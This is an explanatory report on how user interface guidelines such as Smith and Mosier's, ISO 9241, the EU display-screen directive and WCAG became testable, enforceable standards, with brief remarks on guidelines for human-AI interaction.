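# How interface design guidelines became enforceable standards, and what this means for AI interaction

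## Guidelines, standards and law: how advice becomes binding

User interface guidelines are written recommendations for how a computer system's screens, controls and messages should look and behave. Researchers, military agencies and computer companies have compiled them since the 1970s, and for most of that time designers could ignore them without penalty. Some of the advice is now compulsory. With some exceptions, US federal agencies, for example, must buy software and websites that meet published requirements for accessibility to people with disabilities, and the European Union has put similar duties on many private companies. Other advice, some of it older and more widely taught, remains voluntary.

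Guidelines for human-AI interaction are recent. They cover matters such as how an AI product should make its abilities and limits clear, and how people should be able to correct its mistakes. Nearly all of them are still voluntary. The main exception is AI disclosure, a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which a growing number of laws require. Whether more of the guidelines can become binding depends partly on their wording and partly on who has the power and the will to enforce them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from older cases that did not involve AI.

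### The early collections

Sidney Smith and Jane Mosier (1986) identify a 1975 IBM compilation as the first widely recognised set of interface design guidelines. Their own report, *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, was the most comprehensive of its day. They wrote it at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, for the US Air Force, whose computer systems were multiplying. It contains 944 guidelines, on topics from data entry to data protection. Each is a single sentence, often followed by an example, exceptions and a comment on the reasoning. Much of the report rests on judgement. Smith and Mosier warned that a citation beside a guideline did not mean that convincing data supported it. When they surveyed people in the field, most preferred a complete set based largely on judgement to a partial set based on evaluated research.

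Apple published its *Human Interface Guidelines* as a book in 1987, with a commercial purpose. It wanted Macintosh programs from different companies to work alike, so that a person who had learned one could find their way around the next. Apple could urge outside developers to use the same menus, windows and commands, but it had no general power to stop the sale of programs that did not.

Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, observed that developers found collections of a thousand rules intimidating, and offered nine heuristics instead. A heuristic is a short, general usability principle that an evaluator applies by expert judgement, such as "Speak the user's language", "Provide feedback" or "Prevent errors". In *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen recalls that the two men drew up the first version in 1989 to grade student exercises in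 Denmark, and calls it a matter of opinion (he remembers ten items, but the 1990 paper has nine). He later revised the list with the help of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups among many variables, and published the new set in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*. The heuristics fit into a single lecture, but evaluators working alone with such principles missed about half of the known problems or more.

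### Guidelines, standards and regulations

A guideline is published design advice that nobody has to follow. A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, with requirements that somebody can check a product or process against. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that people often confuse standards with regulations. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a standard is voluntary and compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, though both may cover the same product features. The international terminology guide on which the treaty draws also allows for mandatory standards. Under the treaty's own definitions, however, a "mandatory standard" is two documents, a standard and a law or contract that refers to it.

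The drafting rules shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations (ISO/IEC, 2021). A product must meet the requirements to conform to a standard, but it can depart from the recommendations. KAN (2015), a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, urged committees to choose between the verbs carefully, because a loose choice leaves users of the standard uncertain about what they have to do. The ISO/IEC rules also allow only objectively verifiable requirements and forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong".

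Smith and Mosier recommended mixed upper and lower case for continuous text, with exceptions for titles and for terminals that displayed lower-case letters badly. They also recommended lines of at least 50 characters, because people read wide columns faster. The line-length advice is testable, since anyone can count characters, but it is still a guideline because Smith and Mosier offered it for optional use.

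Most of Smith and Mosier's guidelines were too general to build from directly, so a team first had to translate them into specific rules. A guideline that each display should have a unique identification could become a rule that titles appear in bold at the centre of the top line, or in capitals at the upper left. Either would work, as long as everyone on the project used the same one. In *Application of Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1985), Smith and Mosier found that recipients of an earlier edition thought the guidelines useful but hard to apply without translation. In a later survey, respondents had applied only 40 percent of them. Smith and Mosier concluded that a manager can enforce specifically worded design rules but not guidelines.

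The table shows the advice on readable text in each successive form. The first row paraphrases Smith and Mosier, and the wording in the other rows is illustrative.

| Form | Possible wording | What a checker would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Use mixed upper and lower case for continuous text. | Nothing, since the designer decides |
| Design rule for one system | Body text appears in mixed case, 60 characters to a line. | The screens of that system |
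| Technical standard, by product feature | Capital letters shall be at least 3 mm high. | The height of the letters |
| Technical standard, by user performance | Test readers shall read the set passage with no more than two errors. | The results of a reading test |
| Process standard | The manufacturer shall test the display with intended users and correct the causes of misreading. | Records of the tests and changes |
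| Regulation | Employers shall provide displays with legible text. | Whatever an inspector or court thinks relevant, often a standard |

Standards that specify product features instead of user performance can exclude designs that are easier to use. The International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia article *Ergonomics Standards* (2011, with text from about 1998) gives the example of early standards for screen characters. Their drafters assumed that every letter consisted of separate dots and set requirements for those dots. Newer typefaces were easier to read but would have failed because they lacked the specified number of dots between characters. They would have passed a legibility test with real readers. ISO/IEC also prefer performance requirements. In their example, a standard for a table should set tests for stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs. They concede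 that performance testing can be slow and expensive.

A process standard prescribes how a manufacturer designs and tests a product, but not how the product looks. This suits interfaces where no single measurement of the finished screen would show whether people can use it. Smith and Mosier suggested a similar approach in 1986. They doubted that an outside agency could usefully impose specific design rules at the start of a project, and suggested that it require the contractor to draw up rules and submit them for review. The weakness of a process standard is that a company can complete every step, keep excellent records, and still sell a poor screen.

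Regulations can be vaguer than any of these, because no drafting rule stops a legislature from writing "legible" or "suitable" and leaving inspectors and judges to decide what the words mean. The usability consultancy Userfocus says companies should care about standards partly because disability and workplace safety laws are so loosely worded that meeting a relevant standard is one of the best ways to demonstrate compliance. Interface standards get much of their binding force from specifying how to meet legal obligations that the law states only in general terms.

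### The routes to enforcement

A standard imposes no obligation by itself, as ISO/IEC state, and their rules bar drafters from including legal or contractual requirements in one. It becomes binding only through legislation or a contract. For interface design, this has happened in several ways, which differ in who checks compliance and how serious the consequences of failure are.

A large buyer can make a standard binding without any general law about design, by making conformance a condition of sale. When the buyer is a public body, this condition is called a procurement requirement. The US military did this with MIL-STD-1472, its standard for fitting equipment to human operators. For years the standard covered almost only hardware. A 1981 revision added nine pages on software interfaces, and by 1983 there were 19. Smith and Mosier cited the standard beside 209 of their 944 guidelines, so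 more than a fifth of their optional advice had some counterpart in a document that the military could write into a contract.

The buyer checks whether the product complies, often relying on little more than the supplier's own statement. For accessibility, this is usually an accessibility conformance report, which describes how the product meets each requirement. A supplier whose product falls short may lose the sale, or face a claim for breach of contract if the fault is discovered after delivery. The ILO Encyclopaedia article credits purchasing with getting managers at both buyers and suppliers to consider screen ergonomics at all. Purchasing requirements affect only companies that want the buyer's business, and they work poorly when the buyer doesn't read the paperwork.

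Incorporation by reference goes further, because a regulator names a particular version of an outside document in a regulation and that version becomes law for everyone the regulation covers. The responsible agency or a court enforces it, and depending on the statute, a violation can lead to an order to fix the product, a fine or the loss of public funds. The drawback is that the named version stays in force until the regulator amends the rule, even if the technology has changed. Smith and Mosier wrote for screens of about 24 lines of 80 characters, and noted that many of their guidelines would not suit handheld devices. If a regulation had adopted their 50-character minimum in 1986 and never been updated, it would now prohibit much ordinary text on phones.

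The European Union's arrangement is more flexible. An EU law states its requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the technical detail in a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities take it to satisfy the matching legal requirements. A manufacturer may meet the law some other way, but must then prove that it complies. Manufacturers assess many kinds of product themselves, and independent bodies assess some of the riskier ones. National authorities inspect goods already on the market and can order a correction, a sales ban or a recall.

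Some statutes that affect interfaces never mention them. A law against disability discrimination or deceptive trade practices can apply to a website if a court finds that its design had the prohibited effect. A public agency may bring the case, and where the statute grants a private right of action, affected people can also sue. Nobody checks a design until someone complains, so enforcement depends on who has the money and motive to litigate. A company that loses may have to change the design and, under some statutes, pay damages or penalties. Published guidelines serve as evidence of what a careful designer would have done, or as a benchmark in a settlement. Companies therefore have a reason to follow them even where no law names them, since otherwise they have to guess what a judge will accept.

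Where approval is required before sale, the manufacturer must first submit evidence for a regulator or an authorised body to examine. Medical devices are the main example in interface design. Process standards suit this route well because test records can show whom the company tested, what went wrong and what it changed. A product that fails stays off the market at least until the company has dealt with the objections. Such review is costly for everyone involved, and governments mostly keep it for products that can injure people.

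A private company can also make design rules binding by contract. The owner of an app store sets the rules, developers accept them when they sign up, and the owner's reviewers examine each app before customers can download it. The reviewers can reject an app or remove it later. Apple lacked this power when it published its guidelines in 1987. A store's owner also interprets the rules and can change them, and competition law is the main outside limit on what it can do.

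### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in many respects, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. The first is who wrote the text. A researcher can publish a list alone, while a standards committee has to find wording that manufacturers, users and governments will all accept. The second is whether anyone could test compliance with it, and whether two testers would reach the same result. If they would not, a supplier can dispute every finding.

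Guidelines went unused for years until a buyer, a campaign group or a regulator worried about accidents wanted them enforced. Their effect also depended on who enforced them, and against whom. For example, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia article, the EU's 1990 directive on work with display screens led to duties for employers but none for the companies that made the screens. Employers asked their suppliers for assurances that products "conformed", but these meant little because the directive contained so few design requirements.

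A product conforms to a standard when it meets all the requirements at a stated level. Conformance is stronger evidence about the product than about what changed for its users. A display can pass every test of letter height and spacing and still show the message "Error 459 in column 64", which Smith and Mosier gave as an example of text too cryptic to use.

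## Usability principles in European workplace law

The European Community brought the usability of office software under law in 1990, the year Nielsen and Molich published their nine heuristics. Directive 90/270/EEC, on work with display screens, requires employers to take into account whether software is easy to use and suited to the task. The duty still applies, but it gives inspectors little to enforce because the directive never defines "easy to use" and places the duty on employers, many of whom buy their software from other companies.

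### Where the principles came from

The lecture slide *International Standards* traces the principles to a 1978 study by Dzida, Herda and Itzfeld of how users perceive the quality of interactive systems. That study was the basis for DIN 66234 part 8, a 1988 German national standard on the "dialogue" between a person and a computer. The standard had five principles: suitability for the task, self-descriptiveness (the program makes clear what is going on), controllability, conformity with user expectations, and robustness against errors.

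The international version, ISO 9241 part 10, appeared in 1996 and, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, took the German standard as its starting point. ISO kept the five German principles, with "error tolerance" in place of "error robustness", and added suitability for learning and suitability for individualisation. Part 10 became ISO 9241-110 in 2006. In the 2020 revision, ISO merged individualisation into controllability and added a principle of user engagement.

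The Council adopted the directive six years before ISO published part 10, so the published standard cannot have been the model for the directive's text, which names no standard at all. *International Standards* nevertheless describes the ISO part as the reference for the directive, and people may have used the ISO principles to interpret it later. The German standard already existed when the directive was adopted, but the two are only loosely similar. Another slide, *The History of Usability Definitions*, compares the three documents, and suitability for the task is the only principle that clearly appears in all of them. The table below compares their contents, with approximate matches in the directive's column.

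| Subject | DIN 66234 part 8 (1988) | Directive 90/270/EEC (1990) | ISO 9241 part 10 (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suitability for the task | Suitable for the task | Suitability for the task |
| Information about what is happening | Self-descriptiveness | Feedback to workers | Self-descriptiveness |
| Control | Controllability | Format and pace adapted to operators | Controllability |
| Expectations | Conformity with user expectations | None | Conformity with user expectations |
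| Errors | Error robustness | None | Error tolerance |
| Differences between users | None | Adaptable to knowledge or experience, where appropriate | Suitability for learning and for individualisation |
| General duties | None | Easy to use; apply the principles of software ergonomics | None |

### What the directive requires of software

EUR-Lex's *Minimum safety and health requirements for work with display screen equipment* (1990), the consolidated text of the European directive, requires employers to analyse workstations for risks to eyesight and for physical problems and mental stress, and to remedy the risks they find. Its definition of a workstation includes the software that determines how operator and machine interact, along with the chair, the desk and the diskette drive. Workstations that entered service after 31 December 1992 had to meet the minimum requirements in an annex immediately,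 while employers had four more years to adapt older ones.

Most of the annex covers furniture, lighting and equipment. Its short section on software contains the principles in the table, but an employer only has to "take into account" these principles when designing, selecting, commissioning or modifying software. Under a preliminary remark, the annex's requirements also do not apply where the nature of the task rules them out. The last principle requires the employer to apply "the principles of software ergonomics", but the annex does not list them.

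Even the rule on feedback is ambiguous. Systems must provide feedback to workers "on their performance", which in the English text could mean the workers' performance or the systems'. Germany's Workplace Ordinance, which Fraunhofer FIT's *Guidelines and Standards* summarises, avoids this problem by requiring clear information about dialogue processes. It also goes further than the directive by requiring that employees be able to influence the course of a dialogue, and that the software describe errors and let people correct them with minimal effort. These duties closely resemble the 1988 standard's principles on control and errors, which the directive left out.

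The most precise software rule in the annex concerns monitoring and has little to do with usability. It forbids employers to use any "quantitative or qualitative checking facility" without the workers' knowledge. An inspector can find out whether a program counts keystrokes and whether anyone told the staff, but no similar pair of questions would establish whether the program is easy to use.

The directive excludes cash registers, vehicle cabs and computer systems intended mainly for public use, so it would not normally apply to a badly designed ticket machine.

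### Why it was hard to enforce

The directive binds employers, not manufacturers, because it is worker protection law. KAN's *Work with display screen equipment* explains that product standards come under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, while the directive comes under Article 153, on workers' health and safety. The directive also has no provision for harmonised standards, so software companies cannot claim a presumption of conformity with it.

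This arrangement makes the most sense when an employer commissions its own system and can tell the developers what to change. A small firm that buys a standard accounting package can choose a different package or train its staff, but it cannot redesign the screens. Large buyers have more influence because they can write ISO 9241 into a contract, though the directive does not require them to.

The annex has no measurements for hardware either. Characters must be of "adequate size", and the space in front of the keyboard must be "sufficient". For equipment, though, standards committees could supply the measurements. According to *Published Standards from ISO Technical Committee 159 (Ergonomics), Subcommittee 4*, a guide from HFES, a professional society for human factors, ISO 9241 part 4 covers details such as how far a key moves and how much force it needs. It specifies the technical measurements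 for assessing compliance and provides a test with real users for novel keyboards that would otherwise fail.

The dialogue principles have nothing equivalent. HFES describes the 2006 edition as "formulated in general terms", without reference to any particular situation, application, environment or technology. That generality probably helped the principles outlast the text terminals they were first written for. It also means that "self-descriptiveness" has no unit of measurement or pass mark.

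ISO tried to make some of its software advice easier to check. Part 14, on menus, uses what the ILO Encyclopaedia calls "conditional compliance". A tester first applies criteria to decide whether a recommendation is relevant to the system and, if it is, applies further criteria to decide whether the system meets it. This is a sensible way to handle advice with many exceptions, but it requires a large set of recommendations for each style of interaction, and the directive mentions none of them. Part 12, on the presentation of information, offered guidelines with no formal conformance testing.

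Germany went furthest towards an official test. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published Ergonorm, a procedure for checking whether software complies with ISO 9241 parts 11 and 110. The national accreditation body, DAkkS, which approves testing organisations, then developed it into a document called "Usability Guidelines". According to Fraunhofer FIT, whose staff helped to develop the standards and guidelines, accredited testers had to follow this document for several years, until DAkkS stopped requiring the procedures. Fraunhofer FIT gives no reason for the change.

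Ergonorm bound the organisations that tested software to a common assessment method, but it never required every software company to submit a product. Its withdrawal removed a shared procedure for judging compliance but did not change the employer's legal duty. Fraunhofer FIT, which continues to use the method, says that developers still do not consistently apply the recommendations in ISO 9241.

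The number and frequency of inspections also varied considerably between member states, according to the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the EU occupational safety and health Directives* (2017), which covered 24 directives. This matters because the evaluation identified legal requirements combined with inspection as a key reason workplaces adopt safety policies. Compliance was better in large establishments than in small ones.

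Software also competes with deadly hazards for inspectors' attention. The laws in the Commission's evaluation include rules on carcinogens, and cancer is the leading cause of work-related deaths in the EU. An inspector with limited hours has good reason to check dust and chemicals before checking whether a payroll program explains its error messages, though the Commission's figures do not show how inspectors divide their time.

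### Would two inspectors agree?

Even an inspector who set aside a day for the payroll program would, without measurements, in effect be doing a heuristic evaluation alone. Nielsen and Molich found that evaluators working alone missed about half or more of the problems.

Two people assessing the same interface may find different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. If a program has 20 problems, all equally easy to spot, and two inspectors working independently find ten each, on average they will find 15 between them and have only five in common. The effect is a nuisance for developers because some faults go unnoticed, but it is more serious for an enforcement agency because it leaves every finding open to dispute.

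The usual remedy is to have several people evaluate the product separately and then pool their findings. On the same simplified assumptions, five evaluators who each find half the problems would together find about 97 percent of them, since the chance that all five miss a given problem is one in 32. Real evaluations find fewer when some problems are hard for everyone to see, but pooling is still a good answer to the complaint that a single evaluator misses too much.

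Having more experts evaluate a program can produce a longer list of problems, but it does not establish how many an employer may tolerate, or how serious they must be before the software stops being "easy to use". Five experts could agree on every fault in a program and still disagree about whether the employer had broken the law. Paying five experts is also a lot to ask of an inspectorate, at least for an ordinary office program.

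The alternative is to measure how well people perform with the software. ISO 9241 part 11 defines usability in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and describes how to specify and measure it. A buyer could require, for example, that nine out of ten trained clerks enter an invoice correctly within two minutes. Two testers who gave this task to similar clerks should get similar results without having to judge the design of the menus.

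Someone still has to choose the task, the clerks and the two-minute limit. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that user performance standards are compromises which take considerable time to agree and cannot be complete and scientifically valid in every case. A buyer can settle these details for one product and one group of staff. It would have been difficult to settle them in a directive for every office in Europe, and the directive contains no performance targets. It also does not require employers to carry out such tests and keep the results, although it could have done so.

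### Evidence of the directive's effects

Studies of the directive's effects have mostly looked at health and at employers' opinions. *Better display screen equipment work-related ill health data*, a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, compared its results with earlier research. It found no positive evidence that the British rules of 1993 had reduced ill-health among screen workers. The researchers cautioned that employers might not have fully implemented the rules, and that it was not safe to conclude that the rules had no effect.

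A larger evaluation followed in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. According to Šmerhovský's *Evaluation of the Directive 90/270/EEC (VDU Directive)* (2007), it was the first of its kind in the EU to draw on data from all the groups concerned. The Czech team randomly selected 1,500 enterprises within six size bands and prepared separate questionnaires for employers and employees. HSE's *Evaluation of the success in Great Britain of the Directive* collected data from 1,241 respondents, and its literature review found little relevant research.

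*Evaluation of Directive relating to work with display screen equipment* (2008), a summary by the European trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, reports that most companies in the six countries thought the legal provisions appropriate and judged that the benefits outweighed the costs. Its examples of these provisions are risk assessment, eyesight tests and information for workers, all of which an employer can value without ever having considered the software principles. Companies may also approve of the provisions without complying with them. Šmerhovský reported that some Czech workplaces still did not meet the minimum requirements.

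In its 2017 evaluation, the Commission could not calculate how much the directives had contributed to the considerable fall in accidents at work. It had no suitable comparison group, and when the directives were adopted, nobody had planned how to collect the necessary data. The effect on office software is even harder to measure, because companies had commercial reasons to make their products easier to use whatever the law required.

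### The unfinished revision

Amendments in 2007 and 2019 did not change the directive's software principles. Since 2019 the Commission has been able to make "strictly technical" changes to the annex on its own, but broader changes need new legislation.

The Commission may revise the screen directive through the Quality Jobs Act, a package of employment measures it is preparing. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, reports that this revision is under way, to account for widespread screen use and remote work. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) lists revision only as one of several options, which range from guidance to legislation. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission invited employers' organisations and trade unions to comment until 28 September. On 1 December, when 800 workers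 rallied in Brussels over the act, the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW) was still waiting for it to be published.

The plans for a quality jobs act focus more on working conditions than on software design. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) describes possible action on telework, digital tools, and psychosocial and ergonomic risks, and treats algorithmic management as a separate subject. The plans partly overlap with the old principle that systems should display information at a pace adapted to operators. In a 2025 survey cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service, 48 percent of workers said that digital tools set the speed or pace of their work.

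## The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines: writing advice that can be tested

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) explain how to make web pages usable by people with disabilities, including people who cannot use a mouse and blind people who use a screen reader, which reads pages aloud. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that develops technical specifications for the web, published the first version in 1999, with advice almost as loose as the screen directive's software principles. For the second version, published in 2008, W3C rewrote the advice as statements that a tester could find true or false of a given page. Governments have since put the second version and its successors into purchasing rules and laws.

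### From checkpoints to success criteria

W3C (1999) presented version 1.0 of the guidelines as a stable specification that its members had reviewed, and encouraged website owners to use it. W3C's *List of Checkpoints for Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (1999) contains 65 checkpoints, each with one of three priorities. A developer "must" satisfy Priority 1 checkpoints, because otherwise some people will be unable to access the information. The developer "should" satisfy Priority 2 checkpoints and "may" address Priority 3 checkpoints.

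Many checkpoints were hard to test. One called for "sufficient contrast" between foreground and background colours, the kind of phrase that the ISO/IEC drafting rules forbid. Thirteen contained a condition beginning "until user agents", so some of the advice would lapse once web browsers gained a particular feature. For example, developers were to avoid making the screen flicker until browsers let people control flickering, so a tester had to know what browsers could do. Other checkpoints depended on particular technologies. They told developers to use W3C formats where possible and to keep pages usable with scripts turned off, which became harder as people built whole applications on the web.

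W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* (2008), a technical standard despite its title, replaced the checkpoints with success criteria, each a single statement that a page either meets or fails. W3C wrote the criteria to be testable and independent of any particular technology, which it said would let people use them in purchasing, regulation and contracts. The document still has 12 "guidelines", such as "Make all functionality available from a keyboard", but these are headings for the criteria, and W3C states that they are not testable.

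The table pairs five of the checkpoints with the closest criteria in the 2008 version.

| Subject | WCAG 1.0 checkpoint | WCAG 2.0 success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | Avoid making the screen flicker until browsers let users control it (Priority 1) | Nothing flashes more than three times in any second, unless the flashes are below set thresholds (Level A) |
| Images | Provide a text equivalent for every non-text element (Priority 1) | Non-text content has a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose, with listed exceptions (Level A) |
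| Navigation | Use navigation mechanisms consistently (Priority 2) | Menus repeated across a set of pages keep the same relative order, unless the user changes it (Level AA) |
| Contrast | Provide sufficient contrast for people with colour deficits or black-and-white screens (Priority 2 for images, 3 for text) | Text has a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1, or 3:1 if it is large, with listed exceptions (Level AA) |
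| Plain language | Use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for the content (Priority 1) | Text that requires more than lower secondary education has a simpler version or supplementary content (Level AAA) |

The rewriting weakened the plain language requirement most. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a page used the clearest language appropriate for its content, so the 2008 criterion refers instead to years of schooling, which a tester can at least estimate with a readability formula. But W3C placed the criterion at the highest of the three levels, and advises against requiring that level for entire sites because some content cannot meet all of its criteria. A law that requires only the lower levels therefore omits it. W3C acknowledges that even pages at the highest level will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language and learning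 disabilities.

### Levels, techniques and consensus

WCAG 2.0 has 61 criteria. *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines*, a page from the accessibility software vendor AudioEye, counts 25 at Level A, 13 at AA and 23 at AAA. The levels are cumulative, so a page conforms at AA only if it meets all 38 Level A and AA criteria. For video, Level A requires captions on recordings, AA adds captions for live broadcasts, and AAA adds sign language for recordings. A page with no video meets all three criteria automatically.

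Conformance applies to whole pages, so a developer cannot exclude part of a page from the assessment. If a page is one step in a process, every page in that process must conform too. An online shop with an inaccessible payment page therefore cannot claim conformance for the pages that lead up to it.

W3C keeps instructions on how to meet the criteria out of the binding text. *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2023) describes "sufficient" techniques, which are enough to meet a criterion, and "advisory" ones, which help but may be impossible to test. W3C requires neither kind, so a developer who meets the criterion another way still conforms. The guide also lists common failures, which developers must avoid. W3C updated the guide nine times between 2010 and 2023 without changing the standard. A regulation that incorporates the standard by reference can therefore keep naming the same criteria while W3C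 revises its advice on new technology.

The guidelines are only partly independent of technology. Developers may rely on a technology only in ways that work with people's screen readers and other assistive software, but W3C does not specify which of these products, or how many, must support the technology. A page might work with one screen reader and fail with another, and the standard has no rule for deciding whether that page conforms.

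W3C's working groups decide by consensus, which means that a substantial number of participants support a proposal and none registers a formal objection. The group behind WCAG 2.0 included people from Google, Adobe, IBM, SAP and Microsoft, from universities, and from two US government bodies, including the Access Board, which writes federal accessibility requirements. The US Department of Education paid part of the cost. W3C also took public comments, and its members reviewed the text before it became final. The process was slow, but companies and a regulator argued over the wording of the criteria before they had to apply them.

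### A worked example: text contrast

The contrast criterion, numbered 1.4.3, compares the brightness of text with the brightness of its background:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for ambient light on the screen. Black text on white has the highest possible ratio, 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1.

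To find a colour's luminance, a tester divides each of its red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255. If the result, c, is above 0.03928, the tester converts it to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, and otherwise to c / 12.92. The luminance is 0.2126 times the converted red value, plus 0.7152 times the green and 0.0722 times the blue.

The grey #767676 has a value of 118 for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 gives 0.4627, which converts to 0.1812. Since the three weights add up to 1, this is also the luminance of the grey. On a white background the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54:1, so the text passes. The grey #777777 is one step lighter, with values of 119 and a luminance of 0.1845. Its ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48:1, so it fails.

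W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* derives the 4.5:1 threshold from an earlier minimum of 3:1, which an older part of ISO 9241 and an American display standard recommended for people with ordinary sight. It multiplies that minimum by 1.5 because research had linked 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, with a loss of contrast sensitivity of roughly 1.5 times. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the Level AAA threshold of about 7:1.

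Even with a formula, testing tools disagreed about whether the grey #777777 had enough contrast. Of the eight tools listed in *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours*, five passed it because they rounded the ratio to 4.5, and three failed it. W3C's guidance now rules out rounding, so even 4.499:1 fails. The test procedure in the Access Board's *8. Contrast* also rules out rounding, and it has testers check the size and weight of the letters before failing text with a ratio between 3:1 and 4.5:1.

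Text can have a passing contrast ratio and still be hard to read. Testers measure the colour in the page's code, but browsers can draw very thin letters in a much fainter colour. WebAIM, an accessibility research group in Utah, lists #767676 on white among several combinations that only just pass, and says many people find some of them hard to read.

### Do testers agree, and do the criteria cover the right problems?

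Most criteria can't be tested with a formula. To decide whether a text alternative serves "the equivalent purpose" of a chart, a tester has to determine what the chart is for and whether the text serves that purpose. W3C allowed criteria that required such judgements as long as knowledgeable testers would usually agree, with a working threshold of 80 percent agreement.

Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper checked this in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010) by having 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex web pages. About half the criteria fell short of 80 percent agreement. Experts missed 32 percent of the true problems and had a false positive rate of 20 percent. For non-experts, the figures were 49 percent and 42 percent.

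These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce the whole standard by relying on a single inspector. They are less of a problem for the criteria on which testers agreed, and a regulator can reduce disagreement on the others by publishing a common test procedure, as the Access Board has done. Germany tried the same remedy with Ergonorm, but its testers had to apply principles with no pass mark, while WCAG testers at least start with a specific statement about a specific page.

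Even if testers agreed perfectly on whether a site met the criteria, the criteria could still miss many of the problems users have. In *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire, Petrie and colleagues (2012) asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The WCAG 2.0 criteria covered only 50.4 percent of them. Some problems occurred even where the site had used a recommended technique.

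Defenders of WCAG reply that the criteria are a minimum. W3C encourages developers to go beyond them and to use the advisory techniques. It also aimed the criteria at barriers that particularly disadvantage disabled people, rather than at every usability problem. If the purpose of a link is unclear to every reader, it is not a failure under WCAG, because disabled people are no worse off than anyone else. Some of the problems the blind participants met may have been of this kind.

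The reply is fair to W3C, which never promised that conforming pages would work for everyone. It is less useful to a blind customer once a law adopts Level AA, because the company can then treat that minimum as its whole duty. A regulator could also require testing with disabled people, which would catch problems that no criterion covers, though the results would depend on the people and tasks chosen.

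### How much of the web conforms

Every February WebAIM runs its testing program, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular websites. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that WAVE detected failures of Level A or AA criteria on 95.9 percent of them. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 a year earlier, which WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* calls a significant setback.

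The longer trend is almost flat. In *This, Still Not for Everyone*, Ott (2026) reports that 97.8 percent of pages failed in 2019 and 98.1 percent in 2020, and that the share then fell every year to 94.8 percent in 2025. Ott suggests a statistician would probably call the 2026 increase normal variation. Sampling error is tiny with a million pages, but the list of popular sites changes from year to year. The 2026 share is also the same as in 2024, when the average page had 56.8 errors, so 2025 may have been an unusually good year.

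*Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) quotes WebAIM's view that the rise in errors is probably due in part to more third-party code and more AI-assisted coding. The scan cannot show whether this is right, because WAVE does not record how a page was written. Error counts were also slightly higher in 2024 than in 2026, although developers relied less on AI then. The average home page grew from 1,257 elements in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, an increase of 14 percent. Errors rose by 10 percent, so users encounter more errors per page, although there are slightly fewer per element.

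Because WCAG is specific, it is easy to turn into instructions for an AI model. Amado-Salvatierra (2026), in *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, compared teaching materials that a general-purpose model produced with and without WCAG criteria in the prompt. With the criteria, the average compliance score rose from 24.2 to 96.7 percent. The trial was small, with one model and one evaluator, and the prompt and the scoring both drew on WCAG. The high score is therefore good evidence that the model followed its instructions, but weaker evidence that disabled students could use the materials.

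Automated scans understate the number of failures. Software can find an image with no text alternative, but it cannot reliably tell whether an existing alternative is good. WebAIM (2025) found that 13.4 percent of images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, such as the word "image" or a file name. It also warns that a page with no detected errors may still fail to conform. HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how people build websites, cites a British government comparison in which each of the popular automated tools found fewer than half of the errors.

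Low-contrast text was the most common failure in the 2026 scan, found on 83.9 percent of home pages. It ranks first partly because software detects it well. Developers could have run the same check before publishing, often with free tools, but most either did not run it or ignored the result. A precise criterion makes failures easy to prove, but someone still needs a reason to fix them.

The scans are weak evidence that legal duties can supply the reason. In 2025, home pages with .gov addresses, which belong to US government bodies, averaged 19.6 errors, 62 percent below the overall average. Many of these bodies have had accessibility obligations for years. But government pages also tend to carry less advertising and sell fewer products, and WebAIM found more errors on shopping sites and on pages with most kinds of advertising. University pages did nearly as well as government pages, with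 an average of 23.6 errors on .edu addresses.

### Versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0

W3C published WCAG 2.1 in 2018 and WCAG 2.2 in 2023. Version 2.1 added 17 criteria, many of them for mobile devices, low vision and cognitive disabilities. One extended the contrast rules to buttons, charts and other graphics. Version 2.2 added nine criteria and removed one that required correctly structured code, because browsers and assistive software no longer depended on it. Each version otherwise keeps the criteria of the one before, so a site that meets 2.2 also meets the older versions named in many regulations.

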